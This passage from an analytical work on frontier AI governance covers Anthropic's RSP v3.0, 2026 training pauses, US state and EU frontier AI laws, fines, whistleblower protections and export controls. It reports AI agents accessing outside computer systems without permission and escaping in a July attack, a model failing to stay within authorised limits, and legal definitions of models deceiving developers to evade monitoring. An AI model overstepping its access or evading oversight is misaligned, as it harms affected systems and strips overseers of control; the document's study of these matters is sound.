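In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 without that commitment.

| | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
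|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must pause or delay | Whenever its safeguards fall short of the level its models require | If it clearly leads with a "highly capable" model and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all competitors with such models can make that argument and Anthropic does not match their safety |
| When it may go ahead anyway | In an extreme emergency, after consulting governments | Whenever neither condition holds |
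| Safeguards for much more capable models | Anthropic will define them in advance and put them in place | Anthropic recommends them to the whole industry and sets itself public goals that are not "hard commitments" |
| Who judges whether the risk is acceptable | Mainly the company's staff and executives, who report to the board and the Trust | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, with the board and the Trust if the conduct of rivals is a major reason to go ahead |
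| Who approves changes | The board, after consulting the Trust | The board, after consulting the Trust |

For now, a "highly capable" model is one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. The new promise to delay applies if Anthropic is far ahead or if all its serious rivals are careful, but not in a close race where at least one rival is careless, which is the case critics of self-regulation worry about most.

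Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals is conditional, like the promise in the earlier two-firm game, so it works only if Anthropic can see what its rivals are doing. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions are met and will have to use its judgment.

In one respect the change was smaller than it looks. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a 2024 revision had already widened the exception for emergencies. A footnote in the 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund describe the old policy as starting from strict safeguards that Anthropic could relax if rivals were lax. They say the new one starts from weaker safeguards that Anthropic will strengthen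 if rivals are strict or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed a duty that was about to matter. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to present a case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic stated that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold, but that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 abolished the threshold and kept only a much higher one. Anthropic had by then begun to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, so there was some replacement for the duty.

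The Trust gained some powers. If a major reason Anthropic gives for going ahead is that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, both the trustees and the directors must approve its risk report. Since April 2026 the trustees have also been able to demand an outside review of a report and reject the reviewer Anthropic picks. The Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, interprets the policy and so has a large say in whether the argument about rivals counts as a major reason. By July 2026 the policy had reached version 3.4, its ninth version in less than three years.

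### Anthropic's reasons and the objections

Anthropic (2026) argues in its announcement of version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy that the old version had partly worked. The company built better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons because it had to meet the ASL-3 standard. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months, and governments then began to require developers to publish such frameworks. Anthropic has written a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the laws that require developers to follow what they publish, and it still describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

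Anthropic had also expected that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but in practice it could not tell whether its models had crossed one. By 2026 they passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such a trial ends. Meanwhile, the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. No single company could provide some of the safeguards that later levels might require. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

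In the policy, Anthropic gave competition as the reason for the change. It argued that if one developer paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He had pushed for the change for about a year, so it was not a sudden response to a particular model. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next dangerous thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to build the matching security by then without a pause that might last years. He also thought the old pledge was distorting the company's assessment of risk. Williams and Freund explain that a company has a reason not to declare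 a threshold crossed if doing so means a very costly pause.

Anthropic's official text blames a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off pausing together, but Karnofsky does not think of the race as a coordination problem at all. He finds it implausible that other developers would slow down even if Anthropic did. If he is right, the rivals resemble the firm in the earlier game that values racing at 4 and pausing at 3. A conditional promise would not get such a firm to pause, but a penalty could. His view therefore supports legal restrictions more strongly than he suggests, though he thinks sufficient regulation is unlikely.

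Williams and Freund first criticized the new version but became fairly sympathetic to it. They object that without the pledge, Anthropic is more likely to release a model that poses an unacceptable risk. They argue that breaking the pledge would have brought public scrutiny, while keeping it would have sent a costly and therefore credible warning. A report that calls the risk too high but justifies the release will not have the same effect. They also fear that other companies will follow Anthropic in abandoning the pledge without adopting the new reports. If only regulation can solve the collective action problem, as Anthropic's reasoning suggests, they think the company should campaign harder for it.

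Some supporters felt misled. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Williams and Freund never thought Anthropic was likely to pause under the old policy, so they prefer an honest account of the company's limits to a promise it would break.

That judgment of the rewrite is probably right, but it weakens the case for company governance. Anthropic amended its promise before keeping it became burdensome and gave competitors' behaviour as the reason, so its own policy now contains two premises of the case for law. The policy even proposes the remedy, which is for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. The remaining defence of company governance is that an amendable policy still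 led a company to spend money on safeguards it might otherwise have neglected. Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, makes this claim about the filters. It is plausible, but he is unsure whether they were worth all the effort.

### The pauses of 2026

Several times in 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing accessed outside computer systems without permission, and both companies stopped some of their work in response.

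On 20 July, OpenAI shut down a computing service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Some training soon resumed under tighter security, but for two weeks OpenAI ran no reinforcement learning (in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results) on its latest models intended for release. The company disclosed this on 18 August, apparently after the two weeks were over. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development because of safety concerns.

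OpenAI said it had temporarily slowed the pace of scaling, and stressed in *Pacing our model development* that it had not paused all research, training or products. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller runs and tests continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. On 3 September it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which it had built with its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 specialised chips, Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

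OpenAI restricted Astra in August after concluding that the model might have critical cyberattack abilities. In the following week, the number of chips it allotted to Astra-class models, the most dangerous ones, fell by about 59%. Most of the freed computing power went to other models, whose allotment rose by about 17%. A pause of this kind costs much less than one that leaves data centres idle.

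OpenAI also adopted a standing rule for pausing work. Software monitors training and tests in which capable models use tools, and OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the monitoring takes computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use to run. The design is sensible because work stops when staff are unsure.

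Anthropic's pause was even narrower. On 31 August, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. These environments are sets of tasks and tools that a model practises on, and training that didn't use the paused ones could continue.

OpenAI's September pause was broader. By 25 September the company had announced that it would stop "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India report *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models*. Inference means running a trained model, so the pause covered some internal use of the models as well as training. The wording leaves some doubt about whether training without tools also had to stop, but the press took it to mean a pause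 in training the latest models. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* that OpenAI would resume only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

On 28 September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

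The August restrictions ended within weeks. It is unclear whether the training that OpenAI stopped in September has resumed since October, or whether GPT-6.1 Astra will appear in some later form.

### What the pauses are evidence for

The pauses contradict the strongest version of the case for legal restrictions, which holds that commercial pressure makes such pauses impossible without them. Anthropic and OpenAI stopped profitable work while competing fiercely, and OpenAI gave up a planned release, without an order from any court or agency. Fear of lawsuits and new regulation may have contributed, so the pauses do not show what companies would do without law.

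These pauses are weaker evidence that companies can restrain themselves when doing so puts them at a serious disadvantage. The August pause lasted two weeks, and most of OpenAI's other work continued. OpenAI and Anthropic also slowed down at about the same time, so neither had to let its closest rival gain ground for long. Halting its best model for a year while competitors kept going would be a much harder test of a company's restraint.

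The pauses also came after something had gone wrong. The 2023 pledge was an attempt to use tests to stop before a model became dangerous. By August 2026 Anthropic had no such pledge, and the two situations in which version 3.0 requires a delay do not seem to have arisen. In the July revision, Anthropic said only that it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases. A company can do a lot of good by learning from small accidents, but stopping afterwards is too late if the first serious accident could be irreversible, as Yudkowsky believes.

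Each company also decided for itself what to stop, for how long, and what would count as safe enough to start again. Outsiders had no say and learned most of the details from the companies. A new chief executive, or the same one under more pressure, could therefore decide differently next time, even if these pauses were sincere.

### Requests for outside constraint

In July, several leading safety experts asked for more than voluntary pauses, calling in the staff letter "Pacing the Frontier" for countries to coordinate the pace of development. Fortune took this to mean the United States and China. OpenAI adopted the word "pacing" for its own pause, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that it was important to start building tools to coordinate pacing across companies and countries. OpenAI also wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026) that publishing facts about risks and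 incidents was necessary but not sufficient, and that AGI must be democratically governed.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already complained that government is slow, comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. On 12 September he published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, and Elon Musk posted that Amodei was right.

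Outsiders cannot see whether a developer keeps any of these pledges. Evaluators inside the company would help with this, and would make a conditional promise between rivals more credible. But evaluators who can only observe and report cannot stop a training run, and a company that invites them can presumably ask them to leave. Coordination on pace is harder because competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products, so even companies that want to slow down together may need a government's permission.

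On 29 September, Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed another voluntary commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the companies agreed to maintain internal controls, engage an outside auditor and set up a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. The accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement*.

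The accord covers more developers than any single company's policy, and if all six comply, none loses ground to the others. In the two-firm game, however, its legal penalty for continuing is zero. A company that ignored the accord would not be breaking the law, but it would risk bad publicity and the president's anger, which could be a serious threat to a firm that depends on federal contracts and permits. OpenAI's memorandum with California is narrower but stronger, because the state can take a dispute about it to court. The federal government also has stronger tools available, as the export-control order against Anthropic showed.

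## Enacted frontier AI laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union

California has gone further than the White House accord by making it illegal for a large AI developer to ignore its own published safety policy. The law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that start to apply in 2027. The European Union regulates the same companies through its 2024 AI Act, which has a chapter on general-purpose models (those that can perform a wide range of tasks).

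### How the American laws took shape

Before SB 53, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers of models costing at least $100 million in computing power to adopt a safety programme before training, keep the ability to shut the model down, and withhold it if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In its analysis of the bill, the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee quoted a June 2024 open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". In the letter, a group of current and former OpenAI employees wrote that AI companies have financial reasons to avoid effective oversight, and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would not change this. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53 a year later, in September 2025, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus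 on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts.

SB 53 also became milder before it passed. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. What appears to be an earlier draft required outside audits from 2030, a date the committee chose to give the young auditing industry time to grow, but the enacted law requires no audits.

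New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act lost more through amendment. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that, in their own judgment, would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* defines such harm as 100 serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage. The governor signed the act in December 2025 only after negotiating amendments, which she signed in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments replaced much of the text with California's, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains, and removed the ban on dangerous releases.

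In July 2026, Illinois adopted the same template in SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, and added a compulsory audit. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. The Daily Herald reported that the House passed it unanimously and only five senators voted against it.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act, general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
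| Threshold | More than 10^26 training operations; for the main duties, also revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Same as California | 10^25 operations for models with "systemic risk"; the Commission can designate others |
| Main duties | Write, publish and follow a safety policy; publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | As in California, but report incidents within 72 hours; also file a disclosure statement | As in New York, plus an independent audit every year | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model against theft |
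| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety policy and audit from 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general; a new office in the Department of Financial Services handles disclosure statements | Attorney general; the state's emergency management agency handles disclosure statements | European Commission, through its AI Office |
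| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Illinois penalties come from the engrossed bill, the version the Illinois General Assembly prepared before final passage. In the EU, providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

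### Which developers the laws cover

An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. At that rate, 100,000 of them would reach the three states' threshold in about 29 days and the EU's in about three days. The states count the computing power used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training, which partly answers Ball's complaint that compute thresholds overlook reasoning models. The thresholds would still not cover a developer that found a way to get the same abilities from less computing power.

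The revenue test leaves a larger gap. A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less needs no safety policy. It must still publish a basic report with each new model, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clause in SB 53, reproduced in the AI law database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies only to large frontier developers, as do the penalty clauses in the New York and Illinois laws. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no product to sell could train a frontier model, conceal an accident and owe no civil penalty under these clauses. If researchers left OpenAI or Anthropic to found such a laboratory, it would remain exempt from these penalties until the year after its revenue passed $500 million.

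In SB 53's findings, California's legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but conceded that they might pose catastrophic risks in future and might then need another law. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them. The EU's systemic-risk rules have no revenue test.

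All these duties fall on the model's developer, which in practice is a company. None of the three state laws bars researchers from any particular work or requires them to have a licence for it. A researcher who moves from one large developer to another in California works under a safety policy at both, but the second policy may be much weaker than the first.

### How a safety policy becomes enforceable

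SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a "frontier AI framework", a safety policy of the kind that Anthropic and OpenAI already had. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects the model's weights, and how it manages the danger from models that only its own staff use. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only cases in which the model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes control.

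Suppose a developer's framework promises that, before each new model's release, outside experts will spend two weeks trying to get the model to help with a biological weapon. If the developer releases a model after only one week of testing, it has failed to comply with its framework and the attorney general can sue, even though no statute requires two weeks. If the developer also announces that it did the full test, that false statement about its compliance is a separate violation, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

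The developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. In New York, it can choose another schedule only if the new office agrees. That office can also make rules and consider further reporting requirements, and the developers it oversees pay its costs. This funding partly addresses the worry that legislatures underfund regulators, though the office still needs staff who can understand what developers send.

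A breach of a safety policy can now cost a company money, and an official with no stake in the company decides whether to sue. The statutes apply to every large developer within their scope, so a careful company knows that its rivals must at least publish a policy and follow it. OpenAI and Anthropic may have supported the Illinois bill for this reason, or because it required little that they weren't already doing.

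### What the developer still decides

The state laws do not set a minimum standard for the policy. A developer must describe its approach to each subject, but it could apparently comply by stating honestly that no test result would make it stop training. It must review the policy once a year and may amend it at any time. After a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

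In the example above, the developer could legally shorten the test from two weeks to one, give its reasons, and release the next model on the new schedule. As the text is written, the developer could apparently even change the policy on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and publish the change a few weeks later. Anthropic's removal in February 2026 of its pledge to pause is the kind of amendment that SB 53 allows. These statutes stop a developer from quietly breaking its policy and require it to explain itself when it openly weakens the policy. But the people who hold a company rule can still amend it, which is the first premise of the case for law.

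The mechanism may also encourage vague policies, because a promise of two weeks of testing is much easier to break than a promise of "appropriate" testing. A careful developer with a precise policy therefore takes on more legal risk than a careless one with a vague policy. It can avoid this by writing a modest document for regulators and keeping its more ambitious promises in a voluntary policy outside the law. To limit vagueness, New York's version requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, but courts have not yet interpreted that standard.

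From 1 January 2027, New York and Illinois bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement only has to identify the company, its addresses, its main owners and people to contact. The New York Legislature's text gives the regulator no power to reject a developer because its model is dangerous, so the requirement is closer to registration than to licensing. A developer that fails to file can owe $1,000 a day.

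There are decent reasons for leaving the content to developers. They know more than legislators about which tests are informative, and those tests go out of date quickly, as Anthropic found with its tests of biological knowledge. A statute that prescribed the tests of 2025 would have tied developers to poor ones by 2026. In its findings, California's legislature describes SB 53 as a way to create transparency and acknowledges that "collective safety will depend in part on" developers taking due care. The design is sensible as a way to create transparency, but it is a much less adequate answer to critics of self-regulation, because they doubt that developers will take due care when it is expensive.

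### The EU's substantive duties

The AI Act also requires documents, but some of its duties do not depend on what a company has promised. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, help businesses that build on the model understand it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has systemic risk, and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass this threshold. The provider must also evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and assess and mitigate systemic risks. A provider that honestly announced it would mitigate nothing would break this rule but might not break California's law.

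The Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 that explains how a provider can show that it complies. Its safety chapter calls for a safety policy much like those in the American laws, but also for criteria defining acceptable risk and for reports on each model to the AI Office. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that doesn't sign has to satisfy the Commission in some other way.

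The Commission can demand information, test a model itself and require a provider to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's availability on the EU market, or have the provider withdraw or recall it. SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 give no official a comparable power. But the Commission's powers concern the EU market, and Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A company that trains a dangerous model in California and never offers it in the EU is largely outside the Act. This limit matters if, as Yudkowsky thinks, a model could be catastrophic before anyone sells it.

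### Auditors in Illinois and California

California relies mostly on what developers report about themselves. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from such self-reporting to independent verification. Large developers must hire an auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law's rules on safety policies and reports. This requirement applies from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large. The auditor and the developer must have no financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result.

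The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires that the auditor get access to everything reasonably necessary, including the redacted parts of published documents. The developer can insist that the auditor read the redacted parts on the developer's premises and take no copies. The auditor's report must describe material departures from the law's requirements, assess the company's internal controls and name the people who did the work. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.

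The audit measures compliance, so a developer that follows a weak policy should pass. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, and LawAI objected to the same arrangement in private certification. Banning fees that depend on the result does not remove the auditor's interest in being hired again the next year. Still, an auditor with access to internal records is much more likely than a state lawyer reading a website to notice that a test meant to last two weeks lasted only one.

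California has since begun to build an auditing system that developers do not have to use. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to act on selecting and regulating independent verification organisations, which are private bodies with expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, presented it in his office's press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, as a response to a federal government "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's safety risks.

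An early draft of SB 813 was much closer to Ball's scheme. If a certified model injured someone, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. The official summary of the final version, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), mentions neither this presumption nor any requirement that developers seek verification. So developers get no legal reward for using the new bodies and face no penalty for avoiding them. Customers and insurers might still ask for verification, and the legislature could later make it compulsory, as Illinois did with its audit.

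### Do the fines deter?

Let *F* be the fine for a violation, *p* the probability that the authorities detect and prove it, and *g* the company's gain from it. A company that cares only about money obeys the law if the expected penalty, *p* × *F*, is greater than *g*. This expected penalty is *f* in the earlier two-firm game.

In August 2026 Reuters reported, citing a single source, that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*). At that rate, the company would take in California's maximum penalty of $1 million in about eight minutes, and the $3 million penalty for a repeated violation in New York or Illinois in about 24 minutes. A fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.95 billion.

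Suppose that a company of this size could release a new model a week early by skipping a test that its policy promises, and that the model would raise its revenue by 1%. The extra week would bring in about $12.5 million. Neither of the maximum state fines would deter this, even if detection were certain. The EU's maximum fine would deter it if the chance of detection were above about 0.6%. If skipping the test gave the company a month's head start with a model that raised revenue by 5%, the gain would be about $270 million, and even the EU would have to catch roughly one violation in seven to deter this.

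Some of these figures may overstate the case against the state laws. The company's gain is its profit, which might be a small part of the $12.5 million in revenue. The states' caps also apply to each violation, and a prosecutor might find several in one episode, though the statutes do not specify how to count them. In New York, five violations could cost $13 million.

Other corrections make the EU's threat of a fine look weaker. The 3% is a maximum, and the Commission has to set a proportionate fine. The Act also bases that maximum on turnover in the previous financial year, not the current run rate. If a company had a tenth of its present revenue last year, its maximum fine would be $195 million, less than the $270 million gain.

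Defenders of the laws reply that the fine is not the only deterrent. Let *L* stand for a company's other losses from a proven violation, such as lost customers, cancelled contracts, private lawsuits and senior managers' time. The company then obeys if *p* × (*F* + *L*) is greater than *g*. With an even chance of detection, a $1 million fine and the $12.5 million gain, *L* has to exceed $24 million, or a little over three hours of revenue. Losing one large customer could cost that much. Audits help by raising *p*. Orders can cost a company far more than any fine. If a fifth of its revenue came from the EU, a month's withdrawal from that market would cost it about $1.1 billion.

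This reply seems right for ordinary violations by well-known companies. Anthropic and OpenAI sell to banks, hospitals and governments, and a court's finding that one of them had lied about safety would cost it more than $1 million in sales. But the reply depends on the public learning of the violation, and the state laws keep a lot confidential. Incident reports and the summaries of internal risks are exempt from public records requests, and developers can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security. The reply is also weaker when rivals have equally bad records, because customers then have no better alternative.

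A higher fine would not solve the main problem, which is that a company can legally amend its policy instead of breaking it. A company that finds a safety test too expensive can usually drop it from the policy without being fined. If California raised its penalty to 3% of turnover without setting a minimum standard, companies would probably follow their policies more closely but also weaken them.

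### What staff may report

Employees are often the first to know that a developer has ignored its policy, so protecting whistleblowers can raise the chance of detection more cheaply than an agency could. SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the frontier AI law or that its activities, even if lawful, pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

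The developer may not punish the employee for such a report, or use a contract or internal rule to prevent it. An employee who sues must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. Courts can order the developer to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and can make it pay the employee's legal fees.

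Large developers must also have an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must update the person who made a report every month, and share reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone accused in the report. This could help a board that is poorly informed, as OpenAI's may have been in 2023.

SB 53's whistleblower protections leave out several people who might know of a danger. Late amendments removed the protection for contractors. An engineer outside the safety team has only California's general whistleblower statute, which protects reports of illegal conduct but not necessarily warnings about a danger that breaks no law. SB 53 also does not protect an employee who goes to a newspaper. It would have only partly helped someone in Daniel Kokotajlo's position, because it does not invalidate promises not to criticise the company publicly.

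Illinois follows California closely. Its engrossed bill adds the state's emergency management agency to the authorities that can receive reports, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists stronger internal reporting duties among the act's distinctive features. New York's RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers, so staff there rely on the state's general employment law. The EU's AI Act extends the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to violations of the Act. The directive protects contractors and former workers as well as current staff, and in some circumstances it covers public disclosures.

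The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 with bipartisan support, would cover more people than SB 53. It would protect employees and independent contractors, whatever their job, when they report a violation of federal law involving AI or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to a regulator, the US attorney general, Congress or their own employer. Someone who suffered retaliation would first have to complain to the Department of Labor, and could sue in federal court if the department did not decide within 180 days. The court could order reinstatement and double back pay. Employers could not make staff sign these rights away.

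This bill would apply even to companies with no revenue and would protect researchers at any employer in the country. On its own, it would impose no safety duty on developers. A report has the most force when an official can act on it, but an official may have no power to act on a danger that breaks no law.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

Only California's SB 53 and the EU's law were in force long enough to be enforced in 2026, and the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since August. The first public dispute about SB 53 began in February, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that OpenAI's published framework required for models with high cyberattack abilities. OpenAI answered that it had complied because the safeguards were meant for models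 that could also act autonomously over long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. To win such a case, the attorney general would have to prove what OpenAI's wording meant, and OpenAI could revise it in the meantime.

The attack on Hugging Face in July was much more serious, but it is not clear that OpenAI had to report it under SB 53. The legislature wanted reports of catastrophes, so it defined the law's four kinds of critical safety incident narrowly. Two of them, theft of or tampering with a model's weights and loss of control of a model, count only if they kill or injure someone. The third, harm from a catastrophic risk, counts only above 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke that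 behaviour. Whether the attack fits depends on how the agents escaped and what the test was for.

Attorney General Bonta's November lawsuit over the attack reportedly relies on older laws, under which a court can order OpenAI to change its practices. Under SB 53, he can seek only a civil penalty. One of the older laws, on unfair competition, also allows claims based on violations of other statutes, so SB 53 may still play a part in the case.

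California's Office of Emergency Services is due to issue its first annual incident report on 1 January 2027. New York's office is due to follow a year later, and Illinois' agency in 2029. The reports will combine incidents and will not name the companies involved. Congress could preempt the state laws before some of these reports appear.

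## Export controls on who may work with a technology, 2022 and 2026

An attorney general can enforce the state laws only after a developer has broken a rule. The US Commerce Department can act earlier, by requiring a licence for something that was previously legal without one. In October 2022 the department used this power to restrict what Americans could do for advanced chip factories in China. On 12 June 2026 it restricted who could use Anthropic's newest models, and the company shut them down for all its customers the same evening.

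### How export controls reach people

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the US Commerce Department control "dual-use" items, meaning civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which items need a licence, and for which countries, buyers and purposes. Most exports don't need one, but for some of the most sensitive, BIS states in advance that it will normally refuse a licence, a policy called a presumption of denial.

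The deemed export rule extends the controls to know-how. If a laboratory in Texas would need a licence to send a chipmaking technique to India, it also needs one before its staff explain the technique to an Indian colleague on a work visa. It doesn't need a licence if the colleague has a green card, because that makes her a US person.

The deemed-export rule limits what foreigners may learn in the United States. Under the US-person rule, which covers work Americans do for foreigners, even if no American goods or technology have been exported, an American who lives in Shanghai and repairs only Japanese machines may need a US government licence.

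BIS can impose a licence requirement by publishing a rule, which can take months to prepare. It can also impose one on a company immediately by sending it an "is informed" letter that specifies which dealings now need a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. The government does not publish the letters, though public restrictions often follow. BIS can also notify an individual US person, and may do so orally if it confirms the notice in writing within two working days.

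A wilful violation is a crime that can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. California's SB 53 provides only for civil fines on companies.

### The 2022 rule on Americans in Chinese chipmaking

On 7 October 2022, BIS announced new controls on China's semiconductor industry, one of which required US persons to get a licence before supporting advanced chip production there. When BIS revised the controls a year later in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (Federal Register, 2023), it justified them by arguing that AI built on advanced chips makes military planning and decisions faster and more accurate.

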